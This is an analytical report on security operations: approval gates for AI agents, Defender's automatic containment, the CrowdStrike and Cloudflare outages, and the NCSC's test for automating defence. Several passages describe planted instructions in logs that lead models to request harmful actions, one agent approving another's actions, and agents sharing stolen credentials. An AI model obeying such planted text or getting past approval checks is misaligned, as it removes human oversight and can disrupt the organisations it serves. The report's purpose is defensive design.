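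The models' omissions may be more serious than the actions they added. Across the 800 plans, the models left out 515 of the administrator password resets that the analysts had included, about two-thirds of the total. An intruder who still has a working password can log in again. Neither approval gate could catch a missing reset, but a rule that made the reset mandatory could. In a separate trial with 14 actions and 18 candidate rules, the program did insert missing steps, though the researchers kept that trial out of their main results.

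### Keeping permission outside the model

The results for Claude are a good argument against relying on instructions to enforce an approval gate. Instructions can make a model less likely to propose an action, but they can't guarantee that it will leave the action out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that an attacker can make the model request anything its tools allow.

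If separate software enforces the limit, an attacker gains much less by manipulating the model. The attacker may get the model to produce excellent reasons for isolating the payment server at once, but the software checks only for an approval and blocks the action without one.

This works only if no agent can supply the approval, as one agent did for another at OpenAI, and if the model has no other way to act. An agent that holds the firewall password can change the firewall without passing the check. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents much as an operating system controls programs, therefore routes every tool call through the checking software and blocks actions if that software stops working. This is a drawback for a SOC, because a fault in the checker during an attack would also stop automatic containment, and people would have to isolate machines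 by hand.

SOCpilot's developers didn't test what happens when an attacker manipulates the model. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) tested this in a small trial of a similar system, using invented incidents. Checking only the format of proposed actions prevented few of the harmful ones. Rules about the target and the evidence prevented all of them, but also blocked a few correct responses. When the program stopped checking whether a request relied on text that an outsider could write, such as the browser name in a web log, most of the planted instructions succeeded, because the requests had the right format and broke no other rule.

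An intruder can also target the facts the rules depend on, for instance by giving a malicious machine a name like "backup-server-01". Addington's program looks up a machine's importance in the organisation's inventory and treats any machine missing from it as critical. It then does not isolate that machine, which keeps a forgotten server connected but may also leave an intruder's laptop on the network.

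### A rule engine with a local model

Two designs from September 2026 divide authority differently. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) built the first for schools and universities and describe it in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*. Fixed rules decide how serious an alert is and which playbook applies. The software may block the source address immediately if the risk is high, but it asks an administrator to approve the response to a medium risk. Low risks go on a watch list. A small language model on the organisation's own computer explains the alert and suggests what to investigate, but it doesn't propose the response and can't change the severity or the playbook.

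The software checks a list of protected addresses twice, once when the alert arrives and again just before acting, in case somebody has added an address in between. It records an administrator's approval separately from the result, because a firewall command can fail after a person has approved it. If the system crashes halfway through a response, on restart it looks for the firewall rule it was creating instead of running the playbook again. If it can't confirm that the rule exists, it leaves the case to a person.

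Huynh and colleagues used simulated alerts on one computer to test whether the software worked as designed. It passed all 96 functional tests, and in all 30 borderline cases it chose the severity and playbook that their table prescribed. They didn't test whether the thresholds in the table were well chosen, how often the software would block legitimate users, or whether it would save administrators work.

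They also compared the written analysis with and without the model, running each of ten invented cases three times. The version without it combined the rules with prepared reference notes and met every automatic criterion in all 30 runs. With the model, the system met them all in 18 of 30 runs and took about 38 seconds longer on average. The criteria favoured the prepared notes, and the model was very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But a familiar alert with a known response may not need a language model. Huynh and colleagues suggest using one only for unfamiliar alerts and scattered evidence.

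### SENTINEL-RL's three tiers

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) gives AI more authority. Its system raises an alert when a machine makes a burst of logins. A model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts, then examines the pattern of logins around that machine. The model chooses what to look up next and eventually gives a verdict, but software blocks the verdict until the model has evidence from at least two sources. One language model explains the recommendation to an analyst, and another, called the critic, checks whether the evidence supports it.

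The design has three tiers of permission:

1. The system can search logs and gather other evidence without approval.
2. It can take containment steps that are easy to reverse, such as quarantining an email inbox, once the critic agrees.
3. It needs a person's approval for drastic steps, such as disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues measured detection on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They report that 91% of the system's detections were correct and that it found 87% of the red team's activity. Canale's pipelines detected the red team only once on the same records, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The model had trained on labelled examples from the same exercise, which probably helped. It also had no containment actions to choose from during an investigation, so the percentages don't show how well it would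 choose one.

The paper's abstract gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that ends with human approval, but the paper's breakdown of that time ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. It includes no time for anyone to read or approve the recommendation. Writing the explanation takes most of the 6.3 seconds.

The paper reports no tests of the permission tiers, the simulated copy of the network for trying out containment, the scripts for reversing each action or the emergency switch that returns the system to basic monitoring. It also contradicts itself about the second tier. In one passage, the system can't change anything on the network without a person's approval, but in another it can carry out reversible containment automatically.

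If the second passage is right, the only check on those actions is the critic, which is a language model. A false maintenance note that misleads the first model might also mislead the critic. SOCpilot's program can't be misled this way because it doesn't interpret the evidence. The bank could keep the critic as an extra source of objections and use ordinary code to grant permission.

### Permitted actions and bad rules

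A check like SOCpilot's can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. The models proposed blocking an outside address 90 times when the analysts had not. Such blocks needed no approval under the organisation's rules, so the program let all 90 through. Some may have been good ideas, while others might have cut off a supplier.

Several harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. Isolating one staff laptop does little harm, but isolating 300 one after another stops the office from working. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* calls checks on single actions "necessary but not sufficient" for this reason. Ordinary code can handle the simplest cases by counting actions. Addington's program, for example, calls in a person after more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. An agent that weakens the network's settings a little each week is harder to catch. Detecting it may require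 software that estimates what looks suspicious, and those estimates can be wrong.

The program will also enforce a bad rule. If the bank's inventory lists a payment server as a staff laptop, the check will allow an agent to isolate it without approval. SOCpilot rejects sets of rules that contradict one another, but it can't detect when a consistent set is out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns about outdated lists of allowed actions. It also describes systems that check permission only once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result. In such a system, permission to restart a server during Sunday's maintenance could still work on Monday morning.

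Before a program can enforce approval gates, the bank's managers have to decide which actions need one, and they will sometimes change their minds. Addington recommends that a colleague review each rule change and that the SOC test the new rules on records of old incidents before using them. The test would show which past decisions the change reverses, but someone who knows how those incidents ended would have to judge whether the new decisions were better.

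## Automatic defence in production: attack disruption and the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

SOCpilot checks plans before anyone carries them out, but many organisations already run defences that act on live machines without waiting for approval. For example, automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security products, disables accounts and cuts off computers during an attack. The outages at CrowdStrike in July 2024 and Cloudflare in November 2025 show what can happen when a fault in a defence reaches every machine at once.

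### How Defender contains an attack

Attack disruption looks for several signs of the same attack before it acts. A presentation published by Infinigate (2024), a distributor of security products, gives an example. An employee clicks a link in an email, their laptop connects to an internet address, and somebody signs in to the employee's account from that address. Each event could be innocent, but together they suggest that the link led to a fake login page that captured the password.

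According to Microsoft, Defender groups signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls. It uses several kinds of machine learning for this, including small language models. It can then take four main actions:

- **Contain a device:** block traffic between a suspicious machine and the machines that Defender protects.
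- **Isolate a device:** cut a compromised machine off from almost everything except security services. Microsoft was still previewing this action in May 2026.
- **Contain a user:** stop an account from reaching protected machines, while leaving the account itself active.
- **Disable a user:** suspend the account in the company's directory, so that nobody can log in with it.

Microsoft describes how Defender isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose an action, then another 26 seconds to start and complete the isolation. Few analysts could do this in 128 seconds. But according to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had up to 53 minutes before the first alert.

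An analyst can release a machine or re-enable an account from the incident's page, and isolation also ends automatically after a set time. Microsoft warns that releasing either too early may let the attacker resume. A company script that regularly re-enables all current employees' accounts may also restore accounts that Defender disabled, while the attack is still under way.

Customers can exclude accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automatic containment, as Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains. They have to file a support request to switch off the whole feature. The "Semi" automation level for device groups is easy to misread. It requires approval for some or all repairs, but Microsoft says elsewhere that attack disruption can still act on these devices without approval.

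### Precision and wrongful actions

Microsoft says it keeps precision, the share of detections leading to containment that are correct, at 99% or higher. It tests new detectors in an audit mode and then releases them gradually. Microsoft's own models and experts decide which detections count as correct, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses.

If the 1% error rate is right, wrongful containment is rare. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack* repeats Microsoft's claim to have contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. With that error rate, Microsoft would also have contained about 1,200 accounts by mistake across all its customers. A bank with ten containments a year would expect one mistake in a decade, a far lower error rate than that of the agents in OpenSec.

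But this calculation assumes that errors happen one at a time. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports that in May 2026 an update caused Defender's anti-malware tool to mistake two root certificates for malware and quarantine them. Computers use root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. TechSpot reports that Defender's link checker wrongly flagged ordinary Google search results around the start of September. Both errors came from parts of Defender other than attack disruption, so they don't contradict its 99% figure, but they show how a single fault can cause the same mistake for many customers at once.

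An older error led Microsoft Defender to flag Office files as ransomware (ITPro, *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers*). Microsoft could clear those alerts from its own servers. If every alert had isolated a computer, work would have stopped in many offices.

### Attackers who trigger the defence

An attacker might also trigger containment on purpose. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, Enriquez (2026) tested this in a small simulated company. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), simulated attacks involving several accounts led Defender to disable all 18 of the company's accounts. One belonged to the administrator of the domain, the system that manages the company's accounts and computers, so nobody could get in to repair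 the domain.

A laboratory with 18 accounts can't show how likely this is at a large bank, which would have more administrators and might have excluded some accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It recommends leaving attack disruption on and choosing exclusions carefully.

Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025 in which Defender acted correctly and still caused a false alarm. An employee had entered a password on a fake website, and Defender disabled the account and restricted its logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise Defender had made these changes, so they thought an attacker was spreading through the network and called in the company's security leaders. A SOC therefore needs to see at once which changes its own tools have made.

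The obvious answer to the laboratory result is a list of accounts excluded from automatic response. The bank could exclude one emergency administrator account, lock its password away and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* describes how to exclude sensitive accounts, though the exclusions don't cover responses triggered by the customer's own detection rules. The list should be short, because Defender won't automatically disable an excluded account if an attacker steals it.

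Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes how Defender adjusts containment to a machine's role, so it can restrict a critical server, such as one that handles logins, without cutting it off completely.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Mistakes in ordinary software, not language models, caused the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages. The outages are useful here as evidence of how widely such mistakes can disrupt systems.

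CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for attacks. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the software itself fairly slowly but sends out new detection rules much more often. The rules are separate from the sensor's AI models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in one type of rule:

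1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. Tests and the first few sets of rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value. The sensor never needed to read that field, so nobody noticed the mismatch.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. Its checking software compared the rule with the definition, found 21 fields in both, and passed it.
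4. Sensors tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update disabled about 8.5 million machines in that time, which TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes was less than 1% of Windows devices. But the public depended on many of those machines, and ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* describes grounded flights, television channels off the air, and disruption at banks and hospitals. Few attackers have disrupted so many organisations in one morning, although nobody stole data through the fault.

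Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. People first had to fix these by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs only on 22 July. By 29 July about 99% of sensors were back online, which was within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and the sensor checks that a value exists before reading it. The company also tests every field with a specific value and tests each new rule before release. Rules go to a small group of machines first, then to increasingly larger groups, and CrowdStrike withdraws them if problems appear. Customers can now choose when and where to accept new rules. Before the outage, they could keep the sensor software one or two versions behind, but this did not delay the rules.

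### Cloudflare's oversized file of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and blocking attacks. Its bot detection uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. A file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that it could respond quickly to new bots.

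Cloudflare (2025) explains how the file caused an outage on 18 November:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, letting users see details of more of its tables.
2. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which set of tables it wanted, so it began returning duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features but now had more than 200.
3. The software that handled web traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features. When it received the larger file, it crashed instead of continuing with the old one.

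Some customers were still on an older version of this software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people. This was wrongful containment, even though the model hadn't misclassified anyone.

Errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. The database change was reaching machines gradually, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down by coincidence, and the engineers suspected an attack.

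Cloudflare stopped sending out new files at 14:24 and had installed an earlier one across the network by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began. The last services recovered at 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitored from outside Cloudflare, also recorded failures from about 11:30 and linked them to bot detection.

During the outage, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Enriquez's laboratory had a similar problem when Defender disabled the administrator. A bank needs to be able to switch off an automatic defence without relying on that defence to work.

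Cloudflare first promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers and to add more emergency switches. On 5 December, before it had changed how it released configuration, another instant configuration change disrupted about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare then decided to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. For each software release, a team must define what counts as failure and how to respond. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that this work was complete. CrowdStrike had already adopted staged release for its rules 15 months before the first Cloudflare outage.

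### Staged release and automatic rollback

Staged release limits how many machines a bad update can reach before somebody notices. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent its update to 0.1% of the 8.5 million machines in the first hour, 1% by the second, 10% by the third and then the rest. If it had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the update, about 85,000 machines would have crashed, 99% fewer. If software had stopped the release within the first hour because updated machines had stopped responding, about 8,500 would have crashed.

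The drawback is that most machines would have received the new rules three hours late. The delay could matter during a fast-moving attack, but Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary".

A small first stage can miss rare faults. If an update crashes one machine in 100,000, a first group of 8,500 has only about an 8% chance of including a crash. A full release to about 8.5 million machines would crash only about 85, so staging works best against the faults that would do the most damage.

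Staged rollout also has to cover everything that reaches the machines. Cloudflare was introducing its database change gradually, but the file built from that database went to every machine at once. The gradual rollout therefore didn't protect the network, and it made the fault harder to diagnose because the errors came and went.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a measurement, such as the number of failed requests, crosses a limit. Cloudflare's machines could still receive files, so restoring an old one worked quickly once the engineers knew what was wrong. The engineers also had to stop the production of new files, because the next one might have been bad. The machines that crashed after CrowdStrike's update couldn't reliably download a repair. A safer design keeps the last working version on each machine and returns to it if the new one fails.

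Containment needs its own form of rollback. Defender's time limit on isolation provides one, because a wrongly isolated laptop eventually reconnects even if nobody notices the mistake. An attacker may also regain access when the limit expires, so the SOC should receive a warning beforehand.

### A cap on the number of actions

Staging won't stop a tool that is working normally but has received misleading evidence. Enriquez calls for system-wide limits, and a cap on the number of actions is one of the simplest.

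Suppose the bank has 5,000 laptops and a tool that can isolate 50 a minute. The tool starts treating every laptop as compromised, and people take two hours to notice and stop it. A cap of *c* actions in any 60 minutes limits the tool to isolating at most 2*c* laptops in that time. Without a cap, it isolates all 5,000 in 100 minutes. The last column of the table shows how much the cap would hinder the response to a real attack that has compromised 40 laptops at once, if nobody raises the limit.

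| Cap per hour | Laptops wrongly isolated in two hours | Time to isolate 40 compromised laptops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | Under a minute |
| 100 | 200 | Under a minute |
| 20 | 40 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 10 | 7 hours |

A cap of 100 cuts the worst case by 96% and has no downside in this attack. A cap of 5 makes a mistake almost harmless but gives the attacker most of a working day. The bank should therefore set the cap a little above the largest attack it expects the tool to handle alone. When the tool reaches the cap, it should page someone who can raise the cap or switch the tool off.

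The count should cover any 60-minute period rather than each hour on the clock. Otherwise, a tool with a cap of 100 an hour could isolate 100 laptops just before three o'clock and another 100 just after.

A single cap would be a mistake, because some accounts and machines are more important than others. In Enriquez's laboratory, a limit of three accounts an hour would have left 15 working after the first hour. But if Defender had chosen the three at random, the administrator's account would still have had a one-in-six chance of being among them, and an attacker could try to get that account disabled first. The bank needs both a cap and a protected list, and it should ask its vendor whether the product can enforce them.

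### Why approval would probably not have caught either fault

Someone reviewing CrowdStrike's July rule would have seen 21 fields in both the rule and the definition. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to compare the definition with sensor code that CrowdStrike had released months earlier. An expert looking for the fault might have found it, but someone approving routine updates had no reason to make that comparison.

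Cloudflare could have required a person to approve either the database change or each new feature file. The database change was a sensible security improvement, and to spot the problem a reviewer would have had to know that an unrelated query relied on the old permissions. A reviewer might well have noticed that a feature file had grown from 60 features to more than 200. But Cloudflare produced a file every five minutes, or 288 a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take nearly ten hours a day, and few people would still be paying attention when a bad file arrived.

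Simple automatic checks would have done better. If CrowdStrike had loaded the new rule on a few Windows machines running the real sensor, the machines would have crashed soon afterwards. A program that compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code would have found the mismatch in February. Cloudflare could have counted the features in each file, rejected any file with more than 200 and kept using the last good one.

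People are more useful for deciding how large each stage should be and what level of failure should stop a release. They should also decide when a defence may skip the stages. If criminals are already exploiting a new flaw, the bank may want a new detection rule on every machine within minutes, despite the risk of crashing them. A test can show whether the rule works, but somebody who knows the business has to judge whether the attack is dangerous enough to justify skipping the stages.

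## The UK NCSC's test for automating defence, and the dispute over human approval

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare disrupted their customers while trying to protect them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks accidents like these are why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (21 September 2026) recommends estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky ones first. Some people in the security industry think attackers are becoming too fast for defenders to keep asking for human approval.

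### Why attackers can automate more freely

Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works, and the result is usually clear. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon thinks AI tools are good at tasks with such a clear signal of success. An agent can keep trying until it gets in, and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails.

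Defenders often get no such signal. If the bank's agent adds a firewall rule and no successful attack follows, the rule may have stopped one, or nobody may have tried. The rule may also have cut off a supplier. Chismon gives the examples of a firewall rule that breaks a business function and a patch that takes down the VPN. Some board members, he writes, would see little difference between such a mistake and an attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

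He makes an exception for attack techniques that defenders use on themselves. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he points out that organisations usually test applications before they go live and hand any flaws to developers to fix. A SOC likewise copies data from live systems to a separate platform before looking for attacks in it. In both cases, people have already made sure the search can't harm the business. The repair systems in DARPA's competition had the same advantage, because they worked on copies of programs.

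Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, objects that attackers have constraints too. A criminal whose agent scans the wrong target or leaves evidence may go to prison, while an engineer whose firewall change breaks the VPN faces discipline or a lawsuit at worst. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to attackers whom the police can reach, and much less to a government's hackers.

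If the obstacles are political, buying a product won't remove them. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, points out that a director can approve a maintenance window or replace an obsolete server in an afternoon, and that no AI product can do either.

### Five factors for judging an action

Chismon's framework has five factors. Martin lists them as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape, also in Global Security Mag, calls them scope, potency, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability, which seem to be the same five. Applied to three actions at the bank, they might look like this:

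| Factor | Summarising an alert | Isolating a staff laptop | Isolating the payment server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One analyst | One employee | Every customer making a payment |
| Impact | No direct change | Stops that person working | Stops all payments |
| Criticality | Low | Low | Very high |
| Predictability | The summary may be wrong | High, because the SOC does it often | Low, because many systems depend on the server |
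| Reversibility | The analyst can check the logs | Reconnect in minutes | Reconnect in minutes, then sort out failed payments |

The bank should go by the worst of the five ratings, not their average. Isolating the payment server is fairly easy to reverse, but that doesn't make up for stopping every payment.

ITPro reports that the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person, and Chismon suggests starting with summaries of threat intelligence for analysts. This is sensible, but the framework's five factors cover the harm an action does and omit the attack it allows to continue. Closing an alert would score well on all five because it changes only one record and an analyst can reopen it at any time. Yet in Canale's simulated company, wrongly closed alerts let many attacks continue. An organisation using the framework should therefore add a sixth question about what happens if the machine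 wrongly does nothing.

### Proving that an action is safe

Martin reports that Chismon considers safe autonomous action an unsolved problem. According to ITPro, part of the problem is proving with certainty, not just high probability, that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk. Chismon gives two examples of how AI might help. It could analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, or take a program apart to establish every network call the program could ever make.

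The first is hard. Suppose the bank wants to close a network route that nobody has used for 90 days. If the auditors' software uses that route on one day each year, a 90-day record has about a 75% chance of missing it. More logs would help, but they would cover only past connections.

Analysing the program's code could reveal the annual connection before it happens. But many programs read addresses from a settings file or download new components, so the analysis would have to cover those too. If it succeeded, the bank could let a machine close unused routes without approval, long before an attack, when there is time to check the proof. Chismon hopes to automate this sort of hardening, which would leave attackers fewer ways in and the SOC fewer urgent decisions.

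### Cyber Shield

The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, an automated defence that would use AI agents to protect government networks and critical national infrastructure. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes it as a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the platform and data while companies build the defensive tools.

According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents would start by finding vulnerabilities and threats, later repair weaknesses, and eventually detect and contain breaches. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time. Each organisation would keep control of the agents on its systems and authorise them to make changes.

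Computer Weekly describes a vision in which these agents do not always need human intervention. This is compatible with Chismon's view that a person must weigh each action, despite the apparent conflict, if the system's owner can approve a kind of action in advance. The owner would first need good evidence that the action is safe. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on such problems.

The programme's national scale also makes mistakes more serious. It is planned to block known malicious domains and networks automatically. If the bank blocks a harmless domain, its own staff lose access to it, but a national system could block that domain for every organisation using the system. It would therefore need staged releases like those CrowdStrike and Cloudflare adopted after their outages.

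Finding flaws is easier to automate, and a separate NCSC project called DROMOS found hundreds of possible flaws in government code during a pilot. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, asks whether anyone will act on what a large scanner finds. His question is reasonable, given the backlog of open-source flaws that AI has found.

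### Official guidance on AI agents

In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the UK, the US, Canada and New Zealand) published guidance on AI agents in general. In its summary of the guidance, the NCSC recommends starting with tightly limited pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Before deployment, an organisation should name who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. If nobody can understand, monitor or contain what an agent does, the organisation shouldn't deploy it.

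The NCSC added interim guidance in August after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then choose controls to match. They shouldn't rely on safety features built into the model.

Both documents recommend restricting what agents can do, but a defensive agent needs power over many machines. The bank could at least avoid giving the agent a general administrator's password. If the agent can only call a function that isolates staff laptops, an attacker who takes control of it can disrupt the office but can't read the customer database.

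### How fast attacks move

Waiting for a person to approve a defensive action gives an attacker extra time, and the harm depends on how much the attacker can do in that time. The NCSC claims that AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. This is an official assessment rather than a measurement. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* cites a report in which Anthropic estimated that agents did 80–90% of the work in an AI-run espionage campaign. That figure shows how much work attackers can delegate but gives little indication of their speed.

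The Hugging Face attack is better evidence. OpenAI's agents were sharing working credentials 26 minutes after their first theft, and an approval request early on a Saturday might easily have waited longer.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that fast, autonomous attacks are not new. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers with nobody directing it. AI mostly adds the ability to change plans, because a worm like WannaCry repeats the same exploit and can't look for another way in when that fails. But if ordinary malware could already spread faster than people could approve a response, the case for automatic containment doesn't depend on forecasts about AI agents.

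Evidence from real incidents is less dramatic than the forecasts. Martin notes that by September software makers had released patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that most of the successful attacks in the NCSC's review of 337 incidents used familiar weaknesses, and that no AI use the agency saw in real attacks made a new kind of attack possible.

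Attackers did start using more agents in the autumn. The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) responded to criminals' use of ARTEX and similar tools built for penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found such tools on 8,105 machines, though some may belong to legitimate testers. According to the NCSC, attackers were using the tools to exploit simple weaknesses such as default passwords and misconfigured services, and most of its advice is to fix those weaknesses. It expects AI defence to become the best answer eventually but thinks AI defence programmes will take time to mature.

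The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In December, after two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in AI was changing the risk for every organisation. Organisations would be unwise to wait for a wave of incidents before preparing, but they should fix basic weaknesses, such as default passwords on servers, before they buy an AI agent.

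### How approval brings back the delay

Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues that security teams have designed their procedures assuming they have time to check, escalate and decide, and that the time these steps take becomes the weakness when attackers automate. An AI system that investigates an alert in a minute helps much less if its request then waits an hour for human approval.

Approving each step separately adds to the delay. If containing an intrusion takes six actions in order and each approval takes ten minutes, the approvals alone take an hour. The duty manager could approve the whole plan in ten minutes, but would then have to trust that the later steps will still make sense after the earlier ones.

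Queues also grow quickly when reviewers are busy. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and one analyst can review *μ* an hour. In a standard queueing model, in which review times also vary randomly, the average time from request to decision is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

If a review takes five minutes on average, then *μ* is 12. With 6 requests an hour, each waits ten minutes on average, including the review itself. With 11 requests an hour, the average wait is an hour. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing. A large attack generates many requests just when delays are most harmful to the SOC, and an intruder could set off harmless alerts to delay the request that matters.

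### The cost of asking

A simple calculation can help decide when approval is worth the wait. Suppose a machine wants to isolate something because of an alert. Let

- *p* be the chance that the alert is real,
- *D* be the damage a real attacker does during the wait for approval,
- *W* be the cost of isolating it wrongly,
- *c* be the cost of the review, and
- *e* be the chance that the reviewer approves a wrongful isolation.

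If the machine acts alone, the average cost of its mistakes is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it asks first, the average cost is

*pD* + *c* + *e*(1 − *p*)*W*.

The first term is the damage during the wait, and the last comes from wrongful isolations that the reviewer fails to stop. Asking is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)*W* > *pD* + *c*.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the loss caused by asking the reviewer. The figures below are invented, but the difference between a laptop and a payment server should be realistic.

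| | Staff laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the alert is real (*p*) | 90% | 90% |
| Damage during the wait (*D*) | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| Cost of a wrongful isolation (*W*) | £200 | £2,000,000 |
| Cost of the review (*c*) | £20 | £20 |
| Chance of approving a mistake (*e*) | 10% | 10% |
| **Average cost of acting alone** | **£20** | **£200,000** |
| **Average cost of asking** | **£4,522** | **£65,020** |

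With these figures, the machine should isolate the laptop at once but wait for human approval before isolating the server. The machine's accuracy hardly affects the decision about the laptop, because acting without approval is better whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 3%. For the server, that chance would have to exceed about 97%.

The bank could never confirm such accuracy from its own experience. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is right more than 97% of the time, it would need about 99 correct alerts in a row. It could not safely wait for 99 real attacks on its payment server, and results from laptops may not apply to the server.

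If *e* reaches 1, the reviewer approves everything, so asking adds delay and costs *pD* + *c* more than acting alone without preventing any wrongful isolations. For the payment server, that would waste about £45,000 on an average alert. Asking is still worthwhile there if the reviewer stops at least 23% of wrongful isolations. An attentive person could easily do that, but someone who has stopped reading the requests may not.

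Combining a smaller automatic step with human approval is often better than either choice. Suppose the machine immediately blocks the server's connection to one suspicious outside address while a person decides whether to isolate the server fully. If the block costs £1,000 when it is wrong and reduces the damage during the wait from £50,000 to £10,000, the average cost falls to about £29,000, less than half the cost of waiting for the person's decision without the block.

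The formula leaves out the chance that a reviewer refuses to isolate a server that really is under attack. If that happens 5% of the time and each refusal costs £1 million, asking for approval costs another £45,000 on average, though it is still cheaper than letting the machine act alone. The formula also leaves out mistakes that happen together. Wrongly isolating one laptop costs £200, but isolating every laptop at once costs far more than £200 each, so the machine still needs a cap on its actions. Finally, an attacker who can influence the evidence can make a false alert look certain, so the bank should estimate *p* from past results and from tests with planted evidence, not from the model's stated confidence.

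### Reviewers who agree too readily

The value of approval depends heavily on *e*, and people are often poor at catching a machine's mistakes. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to go along with an automated aid. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that was usually but not always right. Those participants missed events when the computer failed to alert them, and some followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. They did worse at monitoring than participants who had no computer.

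The participants were students in a simple simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate *e* for a SOC. But they are consistent with the worries about over-reliance that Thurner and colleagues heard from SOC staff.

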